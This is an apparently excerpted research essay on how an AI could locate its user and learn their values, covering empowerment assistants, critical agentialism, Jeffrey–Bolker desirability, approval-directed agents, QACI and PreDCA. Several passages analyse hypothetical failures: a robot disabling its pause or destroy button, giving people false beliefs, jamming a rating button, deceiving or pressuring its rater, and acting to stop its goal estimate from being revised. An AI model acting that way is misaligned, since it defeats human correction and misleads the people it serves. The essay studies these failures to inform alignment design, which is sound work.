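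Sotala offers the start of such an account. He suggests that values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the feelings attached to a concept partly encode how valuable it is. Knowing the reasons behind a preference also helps predict how people will revise it. For example, American law traditionally held that landowners controlled all the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Presumably the change did landowners little harm and allowed a new way to travel, but nobody could have inferred that from a record of their earlier preferences alone.

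### Agents inside and above a person

Inner conflict can be described as several agents sharing one body. Suppose the person in the flat sets an alarm for seven every evening for ten days and stays in bed every morning. If the AI treats them as one agent who wants to get up at seven, g is 0, because they never do. If it treats the evenings and mornings as separate agents, one wants the alarm to ring and the other wants to sleep. Each makes the right choice ten times out of ten, so each has a g of 10. The scores don't determine which agent the AI should help. Many people would side with the evening agent before a job interview and with the morning agent if the person were ill.

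A commenter on Steiner's essay suggested that philosophy or psychology might supply a bargaining solution among a person's different wants. The brain presumably has some way of weighing them. The commenter argued that if that process does nothing important, an algorithm could replace it. Otherwise, finding out what it does may be the top priority for value learning.

People also belong to larger agents such as firms, which may pursue goals that none of their employees share. If a firm gives an employee an AI to use, the AI might find that both the employee and the firm are in close contact with it, because the firm receives information through the employee's eyes and acts partly through their hands. Kosoy's procedure could then reject the true hypothesis because it contains two users. If the AI instead picked the more competent agent, it might serve the firm rather than the employee.

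A being can also matter morally while being a poor agent. A newborn baby can cry and feed but do little else. If it makes three yes-or-no choices and all policies are equally likely beforehand, its g can't exceed 3, however much it is suffering. A firm could score far higher, though few people think firms matter for their own sake. A cat would score in between.

An AI that finds only its user could still protect the baby or the cat, because the utility function of a user who loves them includes their wellbeing. This is reasonable for a baby with attentive parents, but it doesn't protect an animal that no user cares about.

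### Whether people are close enough

The same commenter defended treating people as agents, arguing that a model of humans as somewhat complicated thermostats wouldn't predict that someone would write an essay comparing humans to thermostats. In the commenter's chess example, you can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent even if you are much worse at chess and can't predict his moves. You do this by assuming that he wants to win, which takes far less computation than simulating his brain.

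Steiner replied that a different psychological model might also work. Its parts would together play the role that wants play in an agent model, and they might reinforce or oppose one another depending on the context. Such a model could predict that people talk about wanting things even if no part of it represented a want. *Social agency* describes people in roughly this way. In its account, someone who plans ahead applies a series of socially learned patterns, and the mental context determines which patterns become active. *Social agency* then asks why people's behaviour is so easy to explain in terms of wants.

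Another objection is that people can introspect on their desires and thermostats can't. Steiner mostly agreed, but said introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the universe. *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is ought* notes that people may treat their own values as a fact they are gradually learning about, whether or not any such fact exists.

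The most practical defence is that people already manage with fallible ideas of what they want. According to the commenter, an AI only has to do much better than people would without its help. This is convincing for an AI that works in familiar circumstances, but less so for one that changes them, since people's ideas of what they want may fail in the new circumstances.

Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could fit a single utility function to people's choices in some environments and use it to predict their choices in very different ones. They could compare its predictions with those of a model that has several conflicting parts and a description of about the same length. If the utility function predicted just as well without new exceptions, that would be good evidence that people are close enough to agents. If it needed an exception for every new environment,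 people would look more like Steiner's thermostat. Neither result would show which wants the AI should serve, since even perfect predictions don't reveal which choices are mistakes.

### Helping without inferring a goal

If no utility function fits a person well, an AI might still help by giving them more control over what happens. *Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent's actions have on future states. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005, and *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used it to design assistants for people.

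They define empowerment as a *channel capacity*, which in information theory is the most information a channel can carry. Here the person's actions are the message sent and the resulting state is the message received:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is a fixed-length sequence of actions starting in state s, and S′ is the state it leads to. H measures uncertainty in bits, so the difference is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

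Suppose the person is in a room with the door closed and can reliably reach any of four states. If they choose evenly among them, the outcome is uncertain by log₂ 4 = 2 bits beforehand and certain once their actions are known, so their empowerment is 2 bits. With the door open they can reach eight states, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would open the door without knowing where they wanted to go.

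The person also needs control over which state they reach. If the floor were so slippery that every sequence led to one of the eight states at random, knowing their actions would not help predict the outcome, and their empowerment would be 0. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

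### Tests with simulated and real people

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. They compared an assistant that maximised empowerment with others that inferred the person's goal, with 100 trials of each. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

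| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Considers every space as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Considers two goals, neither of them right | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

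Inferring the goal worked best when there were only two candidate goals and one was right. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the two remained stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but took longer.

Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Computing channel capacity would have been too slow, so the copilot got a bonus for states from which ten random trial runs ended in widely spread positions. Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 17 per cent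 with the second. They said the first copilot made parts of the task easier, but how much control they felt they had did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

If the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing. Landing is the point of the game, but it removes the many options a spacecraft has for where to go while it is in the air.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that would work in more complicated settings. Their *effective empowerment* uses the person's actual policy instead of the best possible one:

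E = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. Two neural networks are used to estimate this. One learns how likely each future state is given the person's action, and the other learns the same without knowing the action. The assistant earns a reward when the first network rates the state that actually occurred as more likely than the second does.

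The difference between effective empowerment and channel capacity matters for people with fixed habits. If the person in the room always goes to the same corner, their action is certain in advance, so the effective empowerment of that choice is 0, however many doors are open. An assistant might then have no reason to open a door for them.

On a grid with two blocks, this method and Du and colleagues' method eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested simulated players in *Overcooked*, a game about preparing dishes together, with these average scores:

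| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring rewards | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, since it did much worse than the random assistant in the cramped room. The experiments also included no real people.

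Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward. High empowerment therefore implies high reward on average. The proof assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability β, and it averages over possible rewards spread evenly across all states. No real person's wants are spread that way, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a person with one particular goal.

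### Counting the goals a person can reach

Channel capacity doesn't say whether the person could reach any particular goal if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build their measure from this instead. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they had that goal. Their power in bits is

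W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Someone who can reliably reach any of four states has 2 bits, and someone who can reliably reach any of eight has 3, as before. If they could reach each of the eight only half the time, their power would be log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. The assistant would then choose to give them four reliable options over eight unreliable ones.

This measure leads to behaviour that channel capacity wouldn't. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot should offer about e^β − 1 options to a person with reliability β, which is about 19 options for β = 3. With more options, the person would make so many mistakes that their power would fall. The robot would also ask for confirmation before carrying out some commands, because this gives people a chance to correct errors.

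Other results are less reassuring. If the robot can disable its pause and destroy buttons, it will generally disable only the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it believes that it greatly empowers people, it might disable both. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in what they call a proof of concept, using one small grid with a single simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without guessing which square the person wanted to reach.

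### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that empowers one person may disempower someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5 by 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

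| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a passage. In one, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there, because freeing them never helped the user.

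To explain the large difference in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to help with a particular goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The assistant that maximised empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's options, so it already expected those movements. Their definition counts any loss, however small, so the percentages don't show how much the bystanders lost.

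One possible solution is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but nobody knows what the right weights would be.

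Heitzig and Potham's robot adds people's power together in a way that favours those with the least. In the simplest version, it adds up 1/X for each person, where X is the number of goals that person can effectively reach, and tries to keep the total low. If the person in the flat and the flatmate can each reach two goals, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking one goal from the person leaves them no choice and raises their term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many goals the flatmate gains in return.

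This rule would protect a baby far better than a competence score would, because a baby can reach very few goals. But somebody would first have to list the baby as a person, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that identifying who counts as human could be a problem in very large settings.

### What someone must still supply

Empowerment avoids the need to infer what a person wants, but it depends heavily on the ontology. Suppose the assistant could install a panel in the closed room that lets the person switch four lamps on and off from any of the four places. With 16 lamp patterns, the person could reach 4 × 16 = 64 states, which gives an empowerment of 6 bits. Opening the door instead would give only 3 bits. If the assistant's ontology includes the lamps, it will install the panel and leave the door shut. The panel adds no empowerment under an ontology that leaves the lamps out. Someone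 has to decide which differences between states matter, and that decision contains much of what a value learner was supposed to learn.

The AI must also know which actions are the person's. Myers and colleagues list this as a main limitation, because an assistant might find those actions hard to observe. An AI that treated every signal from a remote control as the person's action would empower anyone or anything that pressed the buttons. Myers and colleagues also assume that the person and the assistant share the same set of states.

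Channel capacity needs no human model, but it counts options that a person might never think of using. The later measures correct this by reintroducing assumptions about people. Effective empowerment uses the person's actual policy. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised measure from a list of requirements in a follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They state that the AI needs a model of how people behave given their goals. This is still less than an assistance game requires, since the AI never has to find out which goal a person has.

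A person may also want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. They don't want assistants to prevent families from having children. Similarly, the addict might ask his flatmate to lock the drug in a cupboard. This puts some states out of his reach, so an assistant that maximised his channel capacity would have a reason to give him the key.

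Heitzig and Potham's robot might keep the cupboard locked, because it weighs what people can do now against what they could do later. It withholds the means of self-harm from someone likely to use them. But it would keep the cupboard locked to protect his later options, not because he had asked. If it judged that he could be trusted with the drug, it would have a reason to open the cupboard against his wishes.

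## Starting from the AI's own inputs and outputs

An assistant that tries to give a person more options still has to know which actions are the person's. The other approach takes only the AI as given, so the Cartesian boundary surrounds the AI instead of the person. It starts from the AI's own observations and actions and works outwards to the physical world and the people in it.

Jessica Taylor, who analysed how an AI might map its ontology to a person's, has also developed a philosophical view that starts this way, called *critical agentialism*. It is agential because it begins from the point of view of an agent, something that observes, thinks and acts. The agent makes conjectures about the world and drops any that contradict themselves or its observations, which makes the view critical in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper.

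Decision theorists usually start with physics, use it to define the consequences of an action, and define an agent as something that chooses actions for their consequences. Taylor instead starts by assuming that the agent can act, then defines consequences by what the agent could test, and finally defines physical laws in terms of those consequences.

### Building physics from tests

A simple hypothesis about consequences is "if I press the suck button, I will then see *clean*". If the hypothesis is false, the agent can find out by pressing the button. Popper called such hypotheses *falsifiable*, and Taylor points out that the "-able" refers to an agent who is free to run the test.

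She treats causation between other things in the same way. "If the match is struck, it will light" is falsifiable for an agent who can strike the match and see what happens, but not for an agent without hands. This resembles the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory, which defines causes through interventions from outside the system.

For physical laws, Taylor imagines an agent that chooses a height in millimetres and drops an object from it. A camera records the object's height every millisecond, and the agent reads the printout. If gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second squared, an object dropped from 2,000 millimetres should be at 1,951 after 100 milliseconds and at 1,804 after 200. A different printout would show that the law is false for this apparatus. The agent can't test gravity anywhere else, so the only law it can test is that the formula holds for every height it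 might choose.

The agent can also test where it is in the physical world. Suppose a computer in the flat keeps a history of its inputs, outputs and internal states. To test the hypothesis that it "effectively runs on" this computer, the agent can behave however it likes until some chosen time, then check whether the computer's recorded inputs and outputs match what it saw and did. A single mismatch falsifies the hypothesis. If two identical computers both match, the agent effectively runs on both. AIXI needed a bridge rule to connect its evidence to physics, and this test serves a similar purpose from the agent's own perspective.

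Taylor argues that the agent can still choose its actions even if physics determines everything its computer does, because the agent can't compute its own action before taking it. An agent that knows a prediction of its action can always falsify it, for example by reading "you will press suck" and pressing left. But the agent can't get such a prediction by simulating the computer's first 1,000 steps. It runs on that computer, so the simulation can't finish until after step 1,000, when the agent has already acted. A faster machine could finish the simulation in time and show the agent the result, but that result would be one of the agent's inputs, so the machine would have to predict the agent's response to it before choosing what to show.

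One commenter objected that Taylor had refuted a determinism nobody holds. Ordinary determinists think some function fixes each action, but they don't claim that anyone knows the function, and perhaps only the universe itself can compute it. The objection is correct, and Taylor's argument doesn't refute ordinary determinism. She offers a way for an agent to treat its choices as open while believing it runs on a physical machine. She hasn't proved the account consistent, but she looked for paradoxes and found none.

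### Pointing from where you stand

Taylor also lists puzzles she finds hard to solve starting from physics. One concerns *indexicals*, phrases such as "my phone" or "the dog over there" whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Speakers don't have coordinates in mind when they use these phrases, though people often treat indexicals as shorthand for coordinates. Coordinates for one square metre of the Earth's surface take about 49 bits, plus another 40 if the universe contains a trillion planets just like the Earth. Taylor compares indexicals to the network address 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it, even without an internet connection.

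An AI could refer to "the person at my keyboard" without first describing that person in terms of particles. Taylor gives the example of someone lost in an amusement park who doesn't know where they are relative to the entrance. They can still see the Ferris wheel and the food stand, so they can draw and use a local map.

Another puzzle is how people refer to things they can't yet define physically. People knew water by drinking it long before chemists found that it was H₂O. A commenter suggested that they could have expressed their uncertainty in physical terms, as "if the H₂O theory is true, this bottle contains H₂O, and if the XYZ theory is true, it contains XYZ". Taylor replied that for the H₂O theory to be true, it has to be true *of water*, so people must already be able to refer to water. Much of what people value also lacks a physical definition. The person in the flat wants a clean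 floor but has never defined "clean" in terms of dust particles.

The strongest objection came from a commenter who used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Suppose intelligent creatures evolved in the grid, talked about their surroundings and developed theories in which their own viewpoint was fundamental. An outside observer could explain all of this using the grid's rules, and would conclude that the creatures were confused. The commenter asked why we should think our own case is any different. Taylor answered that the observer is given only a grid of cells. To recognize creatures in it, or to tell that they are referring to things, the observer has to use concepts learned from their own experience. The creatures would be in the same position if they studied us, and she hopes both sides could eventually share a map that treats neither as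 special.

That reply explains how an observer would recognise the creatures. But as another commenter repeatedly pointed out, it doesn't show that viewpoints are a basic part of the world rather than just part of how people know and talk about it. An AI looking for its user doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it needs to refer to the user whichever side is right.

A more serious limitation for value learning is that Taylor's account contains only one agent. She calls it "near-solipsistic" and leaves the definition of other agents for later work. An AI could use the description "the person at my keyboard" to decide where to look, but it would still need to know what a person is to distinguish one from a cat walking on the keys. Taylor contrasts her view with Gary Drescher's in his book *Good and Real*, where something makes choices if its actions serve a goal and its inner workings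 take this into account. Drescher's definition identifies agents from the outside, much like an agency criterion. An AI that started from itself would probably need such a definition as soon as it looked for anyone else.

### Wants without a list of worlds

Abram Demski makes a similar change to the concept of utility. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticises *reductive utility*, the view that a utility function takes a complete physical description of a universe and returns a number, which a computer could calculate to any accuracy. On this view, if someone values beauty, their utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on particles. Demski would instead start with the things an agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience.

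He uses the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It gives each proposition a probability and a *desirability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which p could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if p is true:

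Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

The pᵢ don't overlap, and together they cover every way p could be true. They needn't be complete worlds, because the agent can always split them further. The formula is related to a rule about preferences called *averaging*. If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" must not be better than both or worse than both. For example, someone who prefers one museum to another should rank a visit to "one or the other" between the two.

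Suppose the person in the flat gives "the floor looks spotless" a desirability of 8. Then they hear that some vacuum cleaners pour clear resin over the dust. They think that if the floor looks spotless, the dust is gone with probability 0.75 and under resin with probability 0.25. If these are worth 10 and 2, the average is

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

The person could want a spotless floor before hearing of resin, and that preference still makes sense afterwards. But values of 9 and 5 would also average 8, so the rule doesn't determine how much they dislike resin. An AI that had learned only the average of 8 wouldn't know whether to pour the resin.

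Desirability also mixes what people want with what they believe. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, points out that "A or B" becomes more desirable if you prefer A to B and learn that A is more likely than B. Suppose the desirability of a spotless-looking floor falls from 8 to 5. The person may have raised their probability for resin to 0.625 or decided that a resin-covered floor is worth −10, since either change gives exactly 5.

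Demski's example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that calculates utility from a complete history would search for the day when the agent pressed the button. If the agent never pressed it, the program would search forever. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. For example, it might start by giving probability ½ to never pressing it, ¼ to pressing it on the first day, ⅛ to waiting until the second day, and so on.

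| Days that have passed without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent does that. It can compare its options every day without evaluating an endless history.

A critical review posted under Demski's essay changes the example slightly. Someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the agent will ever press the button. The reviewer also thinks the framework gives only a hint of how to solve the ontology problem, since someone would still have to specify the propositions' language and how desirabilities change with new evidence. Kosoy and Appel's theory offers an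 answer to the ontology problem and keeps the utility function.

Demski hoped to get the missing rules from *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. He says an agent using it might put off pressing the button forever if waiting had some benefit, while always believing it would press the button eventually. People watching might strongly object, and he leaves open how they could correct such an agent.

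The framework has a clearer advantage for agents that are part of the world they think about. In Leonard Savage's older theory, an agent must have preferences about every way of matching circumstances to outcomes, including "nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't". In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of Jeffrey and Bolker, the agent may leave out anything it considers impossible and can have beliefs about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". One of the essay's contributors thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as in control of anything.

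Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function. Describing people by these expectations would suit those whose wants don't fit together into one formula for the whole universe, but it would create a new difficulty for a value learner. Bolker proved that if someone's preferences obey averaging and several other conditions, some combination of probabilities and desirabilities fits them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several combinations may fit the same preferences, and they can even differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

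For example, suppose one person thinks the floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and values a clean floor at 1 and a dirty one at −1. Another thinks the floor is three times as likely to be clean as dirty, and values a clean floor at ⅔ and a dirty one at −2. Both give "clean or dirty" a desirability of 0, and one can fill in their other beliefs and values so that they rank every proposition in the same order. An AI that knew all their preferences, and knew that they were perfectly rational, still couldn't tell which person believed what. Further assumptions about their beliefs would remove the ambiguity, but then the AI would again need something like a human model.

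Critical agentialism and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework describe what an agent is and what form its wants can take, but neither is a method for learning another agent's values. An AI that accepted both would still have to use its own inputs to infer the other agent's propositions and desirabilities.

### Treating the human as a source of signals

Designers can try to avoid specifying which part of the physical world is the human. In *imitation*, the AI learns to predict what a person would do in each situation and does the same. Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent* takes the action that it predicts the person would rate most highly. Both designs can treat the human as the source of signals on one of the AI's channels. The AI has to predict keystrokes or ratings, but nobody has to tell it which atoms produce them.

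This is why Christiano expected methods based on human behaviour to avoid ontology identification too. A rating is just a number, so the AI can keep its goal when it switches to better concepts for predicting the rating.

Christiano made a similar point about autonomy. Taylor wanted an explicit model of people's wish to stay in control of their lives, so that an AI wouldn't lock their current goals in place. Christiano replied that people predictably refuse actions that would greatly reduce their autonomy, so an AI that predicted their decisions well enough would refuse those actions too, without a definition of autonomy. Taylor agreed that a good value learner should capture this. The learner would still have to make correct predictions about plans very unlike those in its data, and Christiano was pessimistic about that.

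Imitation also limits the AI to human ability. If the person never checks under the rug, a perfect imitator won't either, though it may work faster and never get bored. An approval-directed agent can choose plans the person wouldn't have thought of, but the person's rating won't reflect effects they don't understand. The only reason Christiano saw to prefer approval to imitation was that copying how a person does a task may be harder than doing it another way.

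Another doubt, which Christiano raises in *Indirect decision theory*, is whether maximising a score for actions would be a satisfactory substitute for the principle "maximise the expected utility of the world". He suggests that this principle might be very useful for organising a whole system.

### Finding a record instead of a person

People rate most actions after a few seconds' thought, and an AI might do better to follow the conclusions they would reach if they thought for years. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers approaches that specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines such a goal precisely. As far as Christiano knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead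 to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

A goal written in mathematics has to refer to the person somehow. Nobody can write down a definition of a person, but anyone can copy out a computer file bit by bit. The goal can therefore mention a file that the person handled and leave the person undefined. Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), does this. Kosoy's PreDCA inspired it, but Leake found it hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind. QACI works as follows:

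1. The AI generates a large file of random text, called the question, and sends it to the user's computer.
2. The user opens the file, thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, called the answer.
3. The AI, which has done nothing in the meantime, starts to pursue its goal. The goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different.

On the real day, the question is noise that marks a place in the world where the AI can imagine other text. For example, the AI can consider what the user would have sent back if the file had contained a request for a utility function that represents human values. The next imagined question contains that answer and a request to improve it. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning that the user has finished, followed by a utility function in formal notation. The AI doesn't have to interpret ordinary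 language, because it passes each text on unchanged and only looks for the phrase. An imagined user could also ask for fifty separate lines of thought, or write software for later imagined users.

The question is easy to recognise because it is random, and the chance that 1,000 particular random bits appear by accident in any given place is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But copies of the file may exist in several places, such as the AI's memory, a network cable and the user's disk. If the AI imagines changing its own copy after the file has been sent, the user still reads the old text. The mathematics therefore has to select a copy that the user will read, and *the QACI alignment plan* lists this "blob location problem" as a separate research topic.

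*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* gives a partial answer with a "carver" function, which splits a world into the question and everything else. The function also returns a way to extract the corresponding data from any other world and a way to replace it with different text. In the vast majority of other worlds, the extraction returns "garbage", but the hope is that it works often enough for the right answers to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later wrote out the full goal in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but completing the formula doesn't show that the right answers will outweigh the noise.

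If the location step works, QACI avoids some of the hardest questions about people. Designers don't have to decide whether a notebook is part of the user, because the user, the notebook and the coffee together turn a question into an answer. The AI also doesn't have to guess which of the user's habits are mistakes, because the user is responsible for identifying them.

These advantages depend on a long chain of imagined days going well. Suppose each answer has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error that no later answer corrects. A chain of 100 answers then avoids such errors with probability 0.37, and a chain of 1,000 with probability 0.00004. Users who check earlier work could do much better, but every link is the same person on the same day, so they may overlook the same error every time.

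The AI must also predict how someone would respond to text that nobody sent them. Leake would let it choose between rough guesses and detailed simulations. A detailed enough simulation might itself be someone who can suffer. Leake expects an aligned AI to handle this problem because it would care about its own computations as well as the rest of the world, but this assumes the AI has already found the right goal.

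### Who is at the other end

An AI that uses imitation, approval or QACI serves whoever produces the signal. If the flatmate sits down at the computer on the day of the QACI question, the AI will consult the flatmate for the rest of its existence. A locked door can prevent this, but it is harder to protect the source of the signal from the AI itself.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner learns from ratings between 0 and 10 and can take any of these actions:

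| Action | Rating if the person considers it beforehand | Rating that arrives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 8 | 8 |
| Pour resin over the dust | 2 | 9 |
| Beep until the person gives a high rating | 1 | 9 |
| Jam the rating button at 10 | 0 | 10 |

An AI that maximises the rating it receives will jam the button or, if it can't, deceive the person or wear them down. An AI that chooses actions by the ratings people would give them beforehand will clean the floor, which is why it makes sense to ask for approval of actions instead of rewarding results. But as long as the training data covers only ordinary cleaning, the two kinds of rating are the same, so we can't tell from the data which one the AI has learned to predict. The person also has to understand what they are rating. They might give resin a 7 if the AI called it "a clear protective coating".

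In Taylor's account of physics, an agent tests a function by typing numbers into a terminal, and the results are evidence about the function only if it is connected to the terminal. She calls this a *bridge condition*. Interpreting a 10 as the person's approval also depends on a bridge condition, namely that the person's judgement controls the number. An AI that receives only ratings can't test this, because a button stuck on 10 produces the same ratings as a user who always approves. It also can't test the hypothesis that simulators produce all its inputs.

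A camera would help the AI check, but the AI would then have to recognise the person in the picture and tell whether they were calm, informed and free to say no, which brings back the problems the channel was supposed to avoid. Passwords and guards can keep other people away from the keyboard, but they can't detect that the AI's last message misled the user. Designers can also restrict what the AI can do between ratings. That is practical for a vacuum cleaner but becomes harder as the AI's work affects more of the user's life.

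QACI protects the channel by having the user answer the question before the AI starts to act, so the AI can't deceive or pressure them. Leake accepts that this locks in the user's values and considers it desirable. But it also means that the living user can't correct the AI directly. In one version of QACI, the AI consults the imagined user before each decision, taking into account what it has observed so far. If the real user complained a year later, the AI would act on the complaint only if it predicted that the earlier user would have wanted it to. An approval-directed agent would receive the complaint as a low rating, unless it had already tampered with the rating button.

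## Looking for people inside a learned world model

An AI that receives only ratings can't detect whether the person still controls the rating button, but an AI with a good model of the world might be able to. In most current systems, that model is a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts well, and nobody decides what any of the numbers stand for, so the network develops its own ontology. A network that predicts events in the flat well may already contain a pattern that stands for the person who lives there. Designers could then look for this pattern instead of defining a person from scratch.

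### PreDCA for a neural network

*Finding Goals in the World Model* applies this idea to a stripped-down version of Kosoy's PreDCA. It leaves out the precursors and assumes that a highly capable AI will have two separate parts: a learned world model, and a process that searches for actions with good predicted results. Three modules connect these parts. An "Agentometer" finds agents in the world model, a recogniser picks out the operator (the one person the AI serves), and a "Utiliscope" infers what the operator wants. The whole system works as follows:

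1. The world model learns only to predict observations. It represents the world at each moment by a *latent state*, a list of numbers that it updates as new observations arrive.
2. During this training, the Agentometer and the recogniser search the model for the operator. They produce a probability for each policy the operator might be following.
3. The Utiliscope turns these into a probability for each utility function, favouring simple goals that the operator pursues competently. The utility functions score sequences of latent states, so they are written in the network's ontology.
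4. Once the inferred utility function is good enough, the designers connect the module that chooses actions.
5. The world model keeps learning, which should also improve the estimate of what the operator wants.

To estimate the operator's policy, the AI can draw on everything the model has learned about psychology and other people.

A commenter noticed a problem with keeping the utility function separate from the world model. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person wants the floor waxed. Waxing is worth 10 if they do and −10 if they don't, and leaving the floor alone is worth 0. Waxing immediately is worth 2 on average, while asking first and doing what the person says is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. But if the AI scores every future with its present average, waxing is worth 2 whatever the person answers. Asking is then worth only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so the AI waxes the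 floor without asking. It also has a reason to stop the Utiliscope from revising that average later. The commenter hoped to avoid this by finding the concept of what the person wants inside the world model and having the AI refer to it, so that the person's answer would change the AI's estimate in the usual way.

The project's small implementation used an agent with fixed inputs and outputs, so it tested only the inference of goals, not whether the modules could find a person in a network. To calculate Kosoy's competence measure g, the AI has to find the computation that represents the person, replace it with random policies and see what the world model predicts. A programmer can replace one function with another in an ordinary program, but in a network, the numbers that help to predict the person may also help to predict the cat and the light from the window, so changing them could change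 all three predictions.

The project's contributors say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network. One of them concluded that finding and replacing these computations was the key difficulty in carrying out the plan, and came to appreciate Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform, which solves the problem in theory. Another worry was that the trained parts might develop their own goals. For example, the world model might aim at something other than accurate prediction.

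### Pointing at the person directly

Another commenter asked why anyone would need the formula for goals. If designers could read a network well enough to build an Agentometer, they could watch which agent-like pattern becomes active when the AI talks to the operator or sees them on camera, then take the preferences from that pattern. On this view, building the Agentometer is the hard part, and a tool that can extract a complete policy should have little trouble extracting preferences.

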